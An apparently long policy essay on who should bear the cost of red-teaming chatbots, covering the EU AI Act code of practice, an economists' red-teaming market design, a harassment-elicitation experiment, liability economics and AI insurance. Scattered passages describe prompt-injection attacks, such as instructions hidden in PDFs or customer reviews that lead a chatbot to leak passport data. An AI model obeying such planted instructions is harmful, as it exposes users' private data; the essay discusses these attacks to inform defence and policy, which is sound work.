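The EU's AI Act does not require a model provider to look for the everyday flaws that would trouble a travel agency, and the provider's own contracts give it little reason to. People who think providers should pay for that work anyway point to the provider's place in the supply chain. One test of a shared model protects every customer who uses it, and only the provider can retrain the model when a test finds a flaw. The provider also sees attacks on all its customers, while each customer sees only the attacks on itself. Supporters also argue that the provider should bear the cost of the model's risks because it profits from the model.

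### How well the premises hold

One test protects everyone if the flaw is shared. In the invented example with 4,000 deployers, a campaign cost $200,000 however many firms relied on the model, and no deployer could justify buying one alone. The argument doesn't apply to local flaws, such as the agency's decision to let its chatbot cancel anybody's trip.

The point about retraining is strongest for closed models, which customers can use but not download. Suppose a tester finds that the model follows instructions hidden in PDF files. The agency can stop accepting PDFs, but every other deployer would still need its own workaround. The provider can change the model once for all of them.

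A provider can also spot attacks that its small customers would miss, because it sees messages across many accounts. A florist and a dentist who each receive one strange message may dismiss it as noise, but a provider that finds it in 300 accounts can recognize an attack. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop the nonprofit held with GitHub, notes that providers can monitor the use of closed models more directly, which may let them respond faster. However, a provider sees the text that passes through its API but not what happens afterwards in a customer's booking system, and it can't tell from the text of a cancellation request whether the traveler or an impostor sent it.

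I find no such clear answer in the premise about profit, because the agency profits from the chatbot too.

The agency saves on staff, and the plugin vendor collects a fee. On this principle alone, all three should share the bill. Economists usually argue instead that a firm should bear the costs its activity imposes on outsiders, because otherwise it will do too much of the activity or take too little care.

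### The ZEW proposal

The most developed plan for charging providers is *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*, a policy brief of April 2024 by Rehse, Valet and Walter. All three are economists associated with ZEW, a research institute in Mannheim, Germany. The European Parliament had just approved the AI Act, which left the details of its adversarial testing to later codes and standards, and the economists wanted to influence them.

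They welcomed the testing developers already did but saw two problems with it. It usually had no defined goal, so nobody could tell when a model had been tested enough. Developers also chose how to reward their testers and what to publish, which invited cherry-picking.

The proposed goal is to measure how hard it is to make a model misbehave in a particular setting, which could mean how much money or skill a tester needs. The setting matters because inventing facts is fine in a short story but harmful in political news. No test can rule out misbehavior entirely, so the result would be a likelihood of failure at each level of effort. A regulator could then decide what likelihood is acceptable, as with other product tests.

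The plan separates four roles:

- The **developer** supplies the model, commissions the test and pays for it.
- An independent **organizer** recruits the other participants and runs the platform on which they work.
- **Red-teamers** try to make the model misbehave and earn a reward when they succeed.
- **Validators** check that each attempt fits the chosen setting, that the output really is unwanted, and how severe it is.

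Validators should be separate from red-teamers. Developers had often asked red-teamers to judge their own success, and people whose pay depends on success are poor judges of it. Both groups should be chosen to suit the setting. A medical model needs physicians, while almost any user could test a chatbot for the general public.

Rewards are higher for severe failures, which draws testers toward the dangerous ones, and for new failures, which discourages hundreds of testers from all submitting the same trick.

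The fee is modeled on the financial audit, in which a company pays an outside firm to examine its accounts. Rehse and colleagues argue that the fee would make developers bear some of the social cost of their technology. It would also encourage them to test their models thoroughly beforehand, since a better model triggers fewer rewards. For startups and small businesses, they suggest cheap capital or funds reserved for red-teaming.

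Suppose the organizer pays an average of $1,000 for each confirmed failure, and testers would find 150 failures in a carelessly built model. The developer would owe $150,000. If it fixed 100 of those failures before the testers started, it would owe only $50,000, so it has reason to spend up to $100,000 on its own testing. But it could save the same $100,000 by commissioning an organizer whose testers find only 50 of the 150. The plan therefore depends heavily on who chooses the organizer.

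### What became of the idea

Part of the plan now has a counterpart in the EU's voluntary code of practice. The first draft envisaged that the EU's AI Office and suitable third parties would test models before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. During the last round of drafting, the think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* that outside assessment should be the default, with an exemption only when a four-week search found no qualified assessor. Opponents replied that outside assessment should remain voluntary because the Act allows either internal or external testing.

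The code's final text of July 2025, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, comes close to what interface wanted. A company that signs must test its model internally and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. It can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

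The provider must also give evaluators access, information, time and other resources, including enough computing power. It may not store or analyze their test messages without permission. Small providers may ask the AI Office for help, much as Rehse and colleagues wanted. But the code does not require separate validators, or rewards based on harm and novelty.

The larger gap for the travel agency is the code's focus on catastrophic and society-wide risks. The code does list privacy among the examples that providers should consider when they look for further risks, and the number of business users among the things that can create risk. A weakness that leaked personal data from thousands of chatbots might therefore conceivably qualify as a systemic risk. However, a systemic risk must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weakness that older models share probably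 would not be.

The economists have since proposed rewards as well. In *Safe AI Made in the EU*, published in December 2024, Rehse and colleagues argue that developers bear only a fraction of the cost of safety failures. They describe product liability as in effect a tax on unsafe systems, and propose that the EU also reward the first developer to reach each of a series of safety milestones. Red-teaming would help to measure whether a model had reached one. Taxpayers would then fund part of the effort to make models safer, though Rehse and colleagues present the plan as a complement to existing rules.

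They also tested the novelty reward, and it backfired. Walter's dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), includes two experiments that the three economists ran with 1,075 people recruited online. Each participant had three chats to get a small language model to produce harassing text. Software scored every answer on how harassing it was and how much it differed from answers that others in the same group had already obtained. One group earned bonuses for harassment alone, while the other earned them for harassment multiplied by novelty, which was also the researchers' main measure of success.

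The group paid for novelty did worse on that measure in both experiments. Its answers were less harassing and, overall, no more novel. Low pay does not explain this. The second experiment changed the pay formula so that the novelty group earned at least as much for the same level of harassment, and the result was the same. Walter and colleagues think that pursuing two goals at once was too demanding. When they counted only answers above a minimum level of harassment, the novelty group's answers were more novel at most of the levels they tried. This suggests paying for novelty only once a failure is serious enough to matter.

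The choice of testers seems to matter more than the pay formula. Participants in the better-performing half produced nearly all the valuable results. Both groups relied heavily on insults and hate speech, which worked poorly, while asking the model for more or nastier examples worked much better. An earlier draft, *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (2025), reports that paying for novelty produced more per unit of bonus money under the first pay formula but not under the second.

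The testers were amateurs attacking one small model for one kind of harm, so professionals might respond differently to the same rewards. The experiments also don't settle who should pay. But they suggest that a provider could waste a lot of money on many unskilled testers.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Accident law offers a more general argument for charging providers. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should tend to fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. If a $10 guard on a machine prevents the same injuries as $500 of training for each worker, making the manufacturer liable gives it a reason to fit the guard.

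If bargaining were free, it would matter less whom the law held liable, since the workers could pay the manufacturer to add the guard. But 4,000 small deployers cannot easily negotiate with a model provider. The agency that spends $40 a month accepts the standard terms or goes elsewhere. So although those terms leave most of the risk with deployers, that is poor evidence that deployers are best able to manage it.

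Whether a provider can fix a flaw more cheaply than its deployers depends on the flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose the provider could train its model to resist a certain hidden instruction for $200,000, while each deployer could block the instruction with a $200 filter. With 4,000 deployers, the filters would cost $800,000, so training the model would be cheaper. With 300 deployers, the filters would be cheaper, at $60,000. The case for making the provider pay therefore gets stronger as more deployers use its model.

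For the chatbot that can cancel anyone's trip, the answer is almost certainly the agency or its plugin vendor. Either could restrict the permission in about an hour, while the provider would have to inspect thousands of booking systems to find the same mistake.

Many attacks fall between these cases. The provider can make a model less likely to follow instructions hidden in a malicious PDF but cannot guarantee that it never will. The agency can limit the damage by requiring a person to approve cancellations. The cheapest protection then combines both measures, and a rule that puts all the liability on one party gives the other too little reason to do its share.

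In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a related test, which is to find the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on that comparison. The provider knows what retraining costs but may not know which chatbots hold passport scans, while the agency knows about the scans but can't judge how easily the model can be manipulated. This makes the provider a good candidate to pay for finding and repairing flaws in the model, but a much weaker candidate to pay for every loss that a chatbot causes.

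### What the provider cannot see

A provider could build realistic imitations of its customers' tools and data, even if, as critics object, it cannot test the real ones without seeing them. A mock travel agency with a booking tool, customer reviews and PDF itineraries would reveal weaknesses that a plain chat window would not. Rehse and colleagues' emphasis on settings also supports this approach. The EU code already requires systemic-risk evaluations to match a model's expected use, including similar tools, where the provider knows how customers use such models.

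A few dozen mock setups might cover the most common kinds of small deployment, but the critics are right that they would still miss the permission that the real agency set by mistake. The provider could at least make the remaining local tests cheaper by publishing its mock agency for plugin vendors to adapt.

### Higher prices and careless customers

Another objection is that the provider will raise its prices. It may well do so, but that is partly an advantage. Suppose the provider in the earlier example bought the three missing campaigns and passed the whole cost on to the deployers equally. Each deployer would pay $150 a year and still come out ahead, as with the pooled fund, but none could free-ride, because the charge would be part of the price.

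This reply weakens the argument from profit, since customers would be paying. An equal charge would be steep for an agency that spends $480 a year on the model, although a charge based on usage would put more of the cost on heavier users. Small providers would face a bigger problem, because spreading the $600,000 cost of the three campaigns over 400 customers instead of 4,000 comes to $1,500 each. A uniform testing duty could therefore help the largest companies keep smaller rivals out.

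Deployers might also grow careless if they knew somebody else was testing the model. This risk depends largely on what the provider pays for. The agency would have little reason to restrict its chatbot's permissions if the provider compensated it for every loss, but it would still bear the losses from its own mistakes if the provider paid only for tests of the model. Whether deployers actually respond this way is an empirical question.

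False reassurance may be harder to avoid. An agency that reads "independently red-teamed" on the provider's website may reasonably think its chatbot is safe. The provider could reduce this risk by stating which tools and attacks the test covered and what deployers still need to check. Partnership on AI likewise recommends that providers give downstream firms guidance on a model's limits and safe development. It warns that responsibilities can otherwise go unmet in a complicated supply chain.

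### Auditors who depend on their clients

The audit model has a well-known conflict of interest. Auditors may lose clients if they report too many problems and get more work if they find few. In 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues published a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

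Factory emissions are easier to measure than a chatbot's weaknesses, so a lenient AI tester might be harder to catch than a lenient emissions auditor. A tester can try less hard and truthfully report finding little. Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards from finance and information security, including public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on other work for the same client, and a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits. They also note that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it.

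Few companies train leading models, so a specialist tester may get much of its income from one of them. Brundage and colleagues consider revenue from a client a problem once it could reasonably seem to threaten the auditor's independence, and suggest that auditors could reduce their dependence by also working for other kinds of AI companies. The EU code requires outside evaluators to have no financial dependence on the provider. This probably doesn't ban all fees, but a tester that gets half its revenue from one provider would surely have trouble meeting the requirement.

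The Gujarat results suggest a simpler remedy, in which the provider pays but someone else chooses the tester. The AI Office could assign testers from an accredited list and set the fee in advance. The developer could then no longer save money by commissioning a weak organizer, as it could under the ZEW plan. Accreditation was also one of interface's recommendations.

### Models with no customer to bill

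Charging providers is hardest to justify when their models are open-weight. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and run the model without opening an account with its maker. The maker may earn nothing from the travel agency and see none of the attacks on the agency's chatbot. It can publish a repaired version but cannot replace the copies already in use. Other people can also remove a copy's safeguards by retraining it. One good test could still help everyone who uses the model, but the other reasons for charging its maker are much weaker.

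These limits could justify more testing before release, because the provider can do less afterwards. Partnership on AI reports a suggestion to hold open models to a higher standard of evaluation for this reason. It gives the provider the main responsibility for safety evaluations, with supporting roles for companies that adapt the model or build applications on it.

The European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025) exempts qualifying free and open-source models from its documentation measures unless they pose systemic risk. The makers of the most capable open models therefore get no exemption, even if they have no paying users to recover the cost from.

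Somebody else can often be charged for testing, because a small agency is unlikely to own the hardware to run a large model, so it or its plugin vendor may rent access from a hosting company. Partnership on AI observes that such hosts may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can. A host could also test the models it offers and include the cost in its fee, although a competing host could offer the same model untested for less. If the plugin vendor runs a downloaded copy on its own server, no company further up the chain sends a bill that could include the cost of a test.

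## The case that deployers should pay

However thoroughly a provider tests its model, each deployer decides what its own chatbot can do. At the travel agency, an employee chose to offer a chatbot, typed in its instructions, uploaded the price list and connected the booking system. People who want deployers to pay for testing base their case on these choices. They add that often only somebody in the trade can recognize the harm, and that the agency earns the revenue from the bookings. They also expect a firm to connect its chatbot to too many systems if it doesn't bear the cost of those connections.

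### Choices that the deployer makes

*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, a 2026 paper, divides responsibility for an AI system into layers. The developer is responsible for how it trained the model, while the provider and deployer are responsible for the instructions, safeguards, audience and use. In one example, a user of a chatbot that searches the web mentions a school shooting, then asks for a map of a particular high school and for local gun stores. The chatbot does not flag the danger because its designer built it not to remember earlier messages. Responsibility therefore shifts from the model's developer toward that designer. If the deployer is a small firm, the designer may well work for the plugin vendor.

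Some mock jurors reasoned similarly in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment on AI accidents. One put 35 percent of the fault for deleting a company's files on the AI system, but said it could delete them only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Software can't pay damages, so a court that agreed would still have to decide which company pays.

Safety engineering supports the argument about harm in a particular trade. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as the roads, speed limits and weather that a self-driving car will meet. Researchers working on large language models more often study dangers that don't depend on one application, such as instructions for making bombs. A travel chatbot that confirms that a named passenger is on the 9:40 flight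 to Lisbon gives a polite and accurate answer, but it may be telling a violent ex-husband where to wait. An experienced travel agent would probably notice this problem, which a provider's tester could easily miss.

A testing pilot in Singapore found that risks depend on context, and the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more broadly in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety does too. They point out that a phishing email can look like any other email, because the malicious part is the web page it links to, which the model never sees. So they think defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model. But they consider the argument weaker for attacks such as prompt injection, and believe developers should bear some of the social cost of harmful uses. Their essay supports testing each deployment more than it supports billing the deployer for everything.

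*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* likewise says that the firm using an AI system best understands how it will use it. But that firm may not know about flaws further up the supply chain, because suppliers keep them confidential or haven't noticed them. The paper proposes keeping a regulated firm primarily responsible and adding duties for its suppliers. Microsoft, which sells AI services to such firms, helped fund the research.

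Experts asked about AI risks in general tend to hold developers more responsible than deployers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rate, from 1 to 5, how responsible different groups were for addressing 24 risks. Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all of them. Saeri and colleagues explain that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. That is a good reason to make developers responsible for weapons and large cyberattacks, but it has little bearing on who should check a booking chatbot's permissions.

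### Connecting too much

Incentives are a stronger reason for deployers to pay than revenue is, since the provider and the plugin vendor also earn money from the chatbot. Suppose the agency can choose between a chatbot that only answers questions and one that also changes bookings. The second would save it $8,000 a year in staff time but needs a $10,000 test every year. If the agency pays for the test, it will choose the simpler chatbot. If somebody else pays, it will connect the booking system and gain $8,000, while others pay the $10,000 and bear any harm the test fails to prevent.

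This argument applies only to flaws in a deployer's own setup, because connecting the agency's booking system does not make the shared model more expensive to test.

Incentives also matter for the people who design an AI system's components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the person who approves a system's last step can face liability while the designer of the faulty memory or retrieval layer does not.

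### The GovAI paper on firms that modify models

The closest detailed study of rules for firms below the model provider concerns a different group. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers firms that modify somebody else's foundation model, for instance by fine-tuning it (training it further, usually on a much smaller dataset), and expressly leaves out firms that use a model as it is. All three authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization in Oxford.

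The distinction between the two groups isn't sharp. Williams and colleagues list prompting and tool use among their examples of modifications, and the travel agency writes a prompt and connects a tool. But they worry about changes that make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, and the agency's prompt, a page of baggage rules, does neither. A plugin vendor that fine-tuned a model would fit their definition much better. It could do damage unintentionally, since fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a model's safety training.

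They compare three options for policymakers:

- **Regulate the modifying firms directly.** A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification itself, but it would have to supervise thousands of very different firms.
- **Regulate the original developers.** They could have to monitor or restrict modifications, for example. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but developers can't foresee every change and might forbid useful ones.
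- **Add no new rules.** Governments could clarify how liability law applies or publish voluntary guidance. Firms could ignore the guidance, though, and victims would struggle to prove that a developer had been careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing voluntary guidance and placing duties on the original developers. They would add duties for firms that modify models only if the modified models still caused enough harm. Ideally, these duties would apply only if a firm's changes had raised risk to an unacceptable level, or were likely to, and if regulating that firm as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce the risk.

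Under one version of the test, if the original model is already regulated, a firm that modifies it has duties if it knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way or has another reason to believe that its changes could create unacceptable risk. The firm would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that it had taken effective measures against that risk. The travel agency would almost certainly have no duties.

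They also worry about small firms, for which complying is relatively expensive. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the rules and hope no regulator notices. If thousands of firms had to write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), there might not be enough experts to write them or check them properly. These problems would probably be worse for firms that only use a model, because there are more of them and they tend to know less about AI.

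### What small firms do about security

The best official indication of what deployers would do if testing were left to them comes from Britain. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the government's science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, covered 2,112 businesses in late 2025. In the previous 12 months, 13 percent had carried out penetration testing and 18 percent had audited their systems for vulnerabilities. These figures include large firms, which do more of almost every kind of security work.

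| Share of UK businesses | Micro (under 10 staff) | Small (10 to 49) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed cyber risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 48% |
| Trained staff in cyber security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 84% |
| Have an outside cyber security provider | 44% | 64% | 42% |

The researchers asked to speak to the person most responsible for cyber security. In micro businesses, only 3 percent of these people had an IT job, and most were owners, chief executives or other managers. In small businesses, the person was most often an office manager. The owner of one micro business had asked their grandchildren for advice but found the answers "way beyond me".

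In one survey, about a fifth of businesses had adopted some AI tools. Among those using, adopting or considering AI, 24 percent had some security practices for managing its risks, and 31 percent had no plans for any. The survey did not cover red-teaming a chatbot, but the share of small firms that do it must be lower still.

Supporters of a duty on deployers can reply that firms test so little because nobody requires them to. They are partly right. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was zero, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Few firms would buy an expensive test to avoid such losses. But these figures are firms' estimates of their own costs, so they leave out most of what a breach costs customers.

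The survey is good evidence that most small deployers won't pay for serious testing voluntarily. It also suggests that if the law required them to commission a test, judge the tester and act on the findings, the job would often fall to an office manager. Few small deployers check their suppliers, so they are also unlikely to press their plugin vendors to test.

### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

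Requiring the deployer to compensate its customers seems to make a specific duty to test unnecessary. In the earlier invented example, the agency would then buy the $10,000 test, because the test reduces its own expected losses by $1,500 and its customers' by $12,000. But that assumes the agency could afford the compensation.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzes what happens when it can't. A firm with assets of $30,000 has no more to lose from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. If care costs x, the chance of an accident is p(x) and the harm is L, society wants the firm to choose x so as to minimize

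x + p(x) · L

But if a firm cares only about its average loss and has assets y smaller than L, it will minimize x + p(x) · y. It therefore takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough. It may also take up an activity it should have avoided.

Suppose the test cuts the yearly chance of a passport leak at the agency from 3 percent to 1 percent, and a leak would do customers $600,000 of harm. The test then saves customers an expected $12,000 a year. If the agency has assets of $60,000, customers could recover at most 10 cents for every dollar they lost. The test therefore reduces the compensation the agency expects to pay by only 2 percent of $60,000, or $1,200. It also saves the agency $1,500 on its own losses, for a total benefit of $2,700, so the agency declines to buy it at $10,000. The agency would need assets of $425,000 before liability made the test worth buying.

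This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the agency pays whether or not it was careless. A negligence rule works somewhat better, as Shavell shows, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability. If the test counted as proper care, it would remove the whole 3 percent chance of paying compensation, and an agency with about $283,000 would buy it, though one with $60,000 still would not.

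Larger awards would not help, since the agency already stands to lose everything it has. Some owners will be more careful than the arithmetic suggests. *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion* (Friehe, 2007) shows that some risk-averse people with limited assets spend more on care than some who could pay for all the harm. An owner whose savings are tied up in the agency might be one of them, but relying on this would be unwise with thousands of deployers.

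### Duties that follow permissions

One response to these problems is to base each deployer's duties on what its chatbot can do rather than on the firm's size. Under a 50-employee threshold like the one in Colorado's 2024 act, a six-person agency with thousands of passport scans could be exempt from a duty that applied to a chain of florists whose chatbot gives opening hours. Williams and colleagues, writing about firms that modify models, also find that size is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk.

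A scale for travel agencies might look like this:

| What the chatbot can do | Possible duty |
|---|---|
| Answer from the agency's public pages | Keep the safe default settings |
| Read the booking of the customer who has logged in | Run an automated scan and check that other bookings stay closed |
| Change or cancel that booking | Also have a person approve each change, or buy an adversarial test |
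| Read passport scans or issue refunds | Buy an adversarial test before launch and after major changes |

A chatbot that reads text from strangers, such as customer reviews, should move up a row because of the risk of prompt injection. Aviation regulators already work in tiers. Williams and colleagues report that minor changes to an aircraft get less scrutiny than major ones, and that an extensive redesign may need a new certificate.

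*Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers AI agents acting for people on online platforms, also ties responsibility to permission. It would hold an agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds what its user authorized. That rule would not help a customer of the travel agency if the agency had authorized the chatbot to cancel any trip.

The main attraction of a permission scale is that the agency can reduce its own duties. If it deletes the passport scans, it saves $10,000 on the test and its customers face less risk. It has this incentive even if it could never pay for a leak, as long as somebody enforces the rule. A regulator would have to watch for evasion, such as splitting one powerful chatbot into two that each fall below a threshold. Some small firms also need the risky permissions, and the scale gives them a reason to test without helping them pay for it.

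### Safe settings and compulsory cover

Minimum safe settings require less of a small firm than a test does. A chatbot could open only the logged-in customer's booking, ignore reviews, and pass every refund to a person unless the agency deliberately changed these settings. In the British survey, 81 percent of businesses had up-to-date malware protection and 74 percent had firewalls across their networks, far more than had done any penetration testing, which gives some reason for optimism about simple measures.

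Certification has spread more slowly. The government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme requires basic controls in five areas. About 24 percent of businesses reported having controls in all five, but only 5 percent reported adhering to the scheme, and 2 percent to the version that includes an outside technical assessment. A rule for chatbots might therefore achieve more if it required the settings themselves rather than a certificate.

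Shavell points out that safety rules in general have two limits. The rules are only as good as the regulator's knowledge, and a firm that follows them doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may take on too much risky activity.

Compulsory liability insurance can address the second problem. Few firms in the agency's position would buy full cover voluntarily. A fair premium for the untested chatbot would be 3 percent of $600,000, or $18,000 a year, and nine-tenths of that would pay for harm the agency could never have covered itself. Some firms also go without insurance because they don't know about it. Of the British businesses without cyber insurance, 39 percent gave this as a reason.

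If the law required full cover and the insurer could verify the test, the premium would fall from $18,000 to $6,000. The test would then be worth $13,500 to the agency, so the agency would buy it. The agency would also have to decide whether keeping passport scans was worth about $16,000 a year in testing and premiums, and it should delete them if not.

But if the insurer can't tell a tested chatbot from an untested one, it charges the same premium for both. The test is then worth only $1,500 to the agency, compared with $2,700 without insurance. Compulsory cover could therefore make firms less careful unless insurers know how to judge a chatbot.

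Requiring every deployer to own enough to pay for the worst case would be cruder. Shavell (2004) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that such requirements can shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A $600,000 minimum would exclude the travel agency even if it tested its chatbot and could easily pay for the remaining $6,000 a year of expected harm. As another remedy, Shavell's 1986 paper suggests extending liability to a party that has assets of its own and can control what the injurer does. For many small chatbots, the obvious candidate is the plugin vendor.

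## The case that plugin vendors, platforms and insurers should pay

The company that wrote the chatbot's code could also be charged, as well as the model provider or the travel agency. The forged-message flaw that Kaya and colleagues found was in the plugins, so only the plugin vendors could repair it properly. A vendor may serve thousands of deployers, and it chooses the chatbot's default settings, which many small firms probably never change.

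*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, describes a safety rule that a vendor could build in. Under this "rule of two", an AI agent may do at most two of three things: read text from untrusted sources, see private data, and either communicate externally or make important changes. If the agency's chatbot can read customer reviews and bookings but can't send email, an instruction hidden in a review can't make it email out passport numbers.

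The agency would need to understand prompt injection to come up with this rule itself. The vendor could block the third permission in its dashboard, which would prevent the same local flaw at every agency and florist that uses the plugin. But a vendor's mistakes spread just as widely. Trout and colleagues report a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's product for building AI agents, that affected every agent built with it and could leak sensitive customer data.

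### What a cheap plugin leaves for testing

Plugin vendors commonly give away a basic version and charge a monthly fee for more messages or features. If the website owner pays the model provider directly, the vendor may earn nothing extra from a busy chatbot. Among the platforms, Shopify charges shops a subscription and takes a share of some app developers' revenue, while WordPress is free software and companies sell hosting and add-ons for it.

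Suppose a plugin vendor has 3,000 customers who each pay $20 a month, giving it $720,000 a year in revenue. A $50,000 adversarial test of the plugin would cost about $17 per customer, or $1.40 a month over a year. If 2,700 of those customers used a free version instead, revenue would fall to $72,000 and the same test would take more than two-thirds of it, although just as many websites would depend on the plugin.

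The first vendor could add $1.40 to its monthly price, but it might lose customers to a rival that doesn't test. The economist George Akerlof explained this problem in 1970 with used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad (the "lemons") but buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the average car gets worse and buyers offer even less.

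The same thing can happen with plugins. Say a carefully tested plugin costs $25 a month to provide and is worth $30 to a travel agency, while a careless one costs $10 and is worth $12. If half the plugins are careful and the agency can't tell which, it will pay at most $21. The careful vendors can't cover their costs and leave, so the agency ends up with a plugin worth $12, although it would have paid for the better one. In this example, careful vendors survive only if they make up more than about 72 percent of the market.

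Plugin vendors also differ from Akerlof's car sellers because a vendor that has never tested its plugin may not know whether it is flawed. Testing could reveal flaws that are expensive to fix, and a vendor that knows about a flaw and ignores it may be in more legal trouble than one that never looked. Vendors therefore need some reward for testing, such as a trusted mark of quality, which either platforms or insurers could offer.

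### Review by the platform

Apple reviews apps and their updates before they appear in its App Store. Its checks include whether they crash, contain hidden functions or mislead users about privacy. Developers pay $99 a year, and Apple takes a commission of up to 30 percent on many digital sales, so developers and their customers pay for the review. The WordPress plugin directory charges nothing, and volunteers check new plugins for common security mistakes and breaches of its rules. OpenAI reviews apps that developers submit for use inside ChatGPT. It checks, for example, whether they work as described and correctly label tools that change or delete data.

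A platform has a lot of power over vendors, because it can refuse to list a product or remove it later without waiting for a new law. But reviewers who handle thousands of products can't spend days attacking each one, and a review soon goes out of date. In June 2024, attackers got into several developers' accounts and added malicious code to plugins already in the WordPress directory, so the original reviews could not have caught it.

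Chatbots are harder to review than most apps. A chatbot's behavior can change when the model provider updates the model, even if the plugin's code stays the same, and much of the danger depends on what each owner connects later. In agent marketplaces, an add-on "skill" can also contain hostile instructions in plain English as well as hostile code. The security nonprofit OWASP published a list of ten such risks in March 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 26 insurance products and exclusions and found none whose wording had yet been updated to address that list.

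A platform could require an adversarial test for plugins with more than, say, 1,000 active websites and charge the vendor for it. That would spare hobbyists the expense and still protect most users. The platform would have a conflict of interest if it earned commissions on plugins it might have to reject, and vendors could still distribute plugins elsewhere. WordPress, for example, lets owners install plugins from outside its directory.

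### Why an insurer might want a test

An insurer that covers losses caused by a chatbot saves money whenever a test prevents one. It can require the test before selling a policy, charge less if the results are good, and refuse to renew if the customer doesn't fix the problems testers found. Customers still pay for the testing through their premiums, so the insurer's main role is to collect the money and make sure it is spent well.

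Trout and colleagues suggest setting insurance premiums using ordinary performance tests to estimate how often a system fails in normal use, and red-teaming to find out how bad a failure could get. In simplified form, their formula multiplies the likely cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. The insurer then adjusts for the type of system and business, and adds a profit margin and a charge for the risk of many claims at once.

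An insurer can also have a reason to pay for a test that no single customer would buy. Suppose the $50,000 test of the plugin would prevent $300,000 of insured losses across its 3,000 websites, or $100 each. An insurer that covers 600 of them would save $60,000 and should buy the test, but one that covers 300 would save only $30,000 and should not. If ten insurers each cover 300 websites, they have the same free-riding problem as the deployers and need to share the cost.

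Insurers have funded safety work before. In 1894, property insurers worried about electrical fires founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to set standards and test equipment. Many retailers came to require its mark, and governments later wrote such certification into building and electrical codes. Insurers no longer fund UL, and the manufacturers that want its mark now pay for much of the testing. In American anesthesiology, malpractice insurers pooled their claims data to find out what was going wrong, and cut premiums by 15 to 25 percent for doctors who adopted safer practices. Anesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though not only because of insurers.

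### Exclusions and specialist cover in 2026

For years, ordinary insurance policies neither mentioned nor excluded AI, which insurance lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, a term defined broadly enough to include almost any chatbot that composes answers. Another, for "Coverage B only", excludes just personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation (Insurance Services Office, 2025, *Exclusion*).

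These exclusions spread quickly. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 exclusion records in force and found no replacement product from an "admitted" (state-licensed) insurer. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that sells insurers evidence about AI risk, cautions that an insurer can file an exclusion with regulators without applying it, but also believes that many companies have lost cover without noticing. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, so some customers may not learn whether they are covered until they make a claim.

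The travel agency's cyber and professional liability policies probably matter more than its general liability policy. Leaked passport numbers usually fall under cyber insurance, and bad travel advice under professional liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed an AI exclusion that applies to professional liability and is much wider than the standard general liability exclusion. Leung and colleagues judged that Berkley's wording clearly excluded 39 of the 55 AI threats they listed, compared with three for the standard wording. They read the standard wording narrowly, but a court might read it more broadly.

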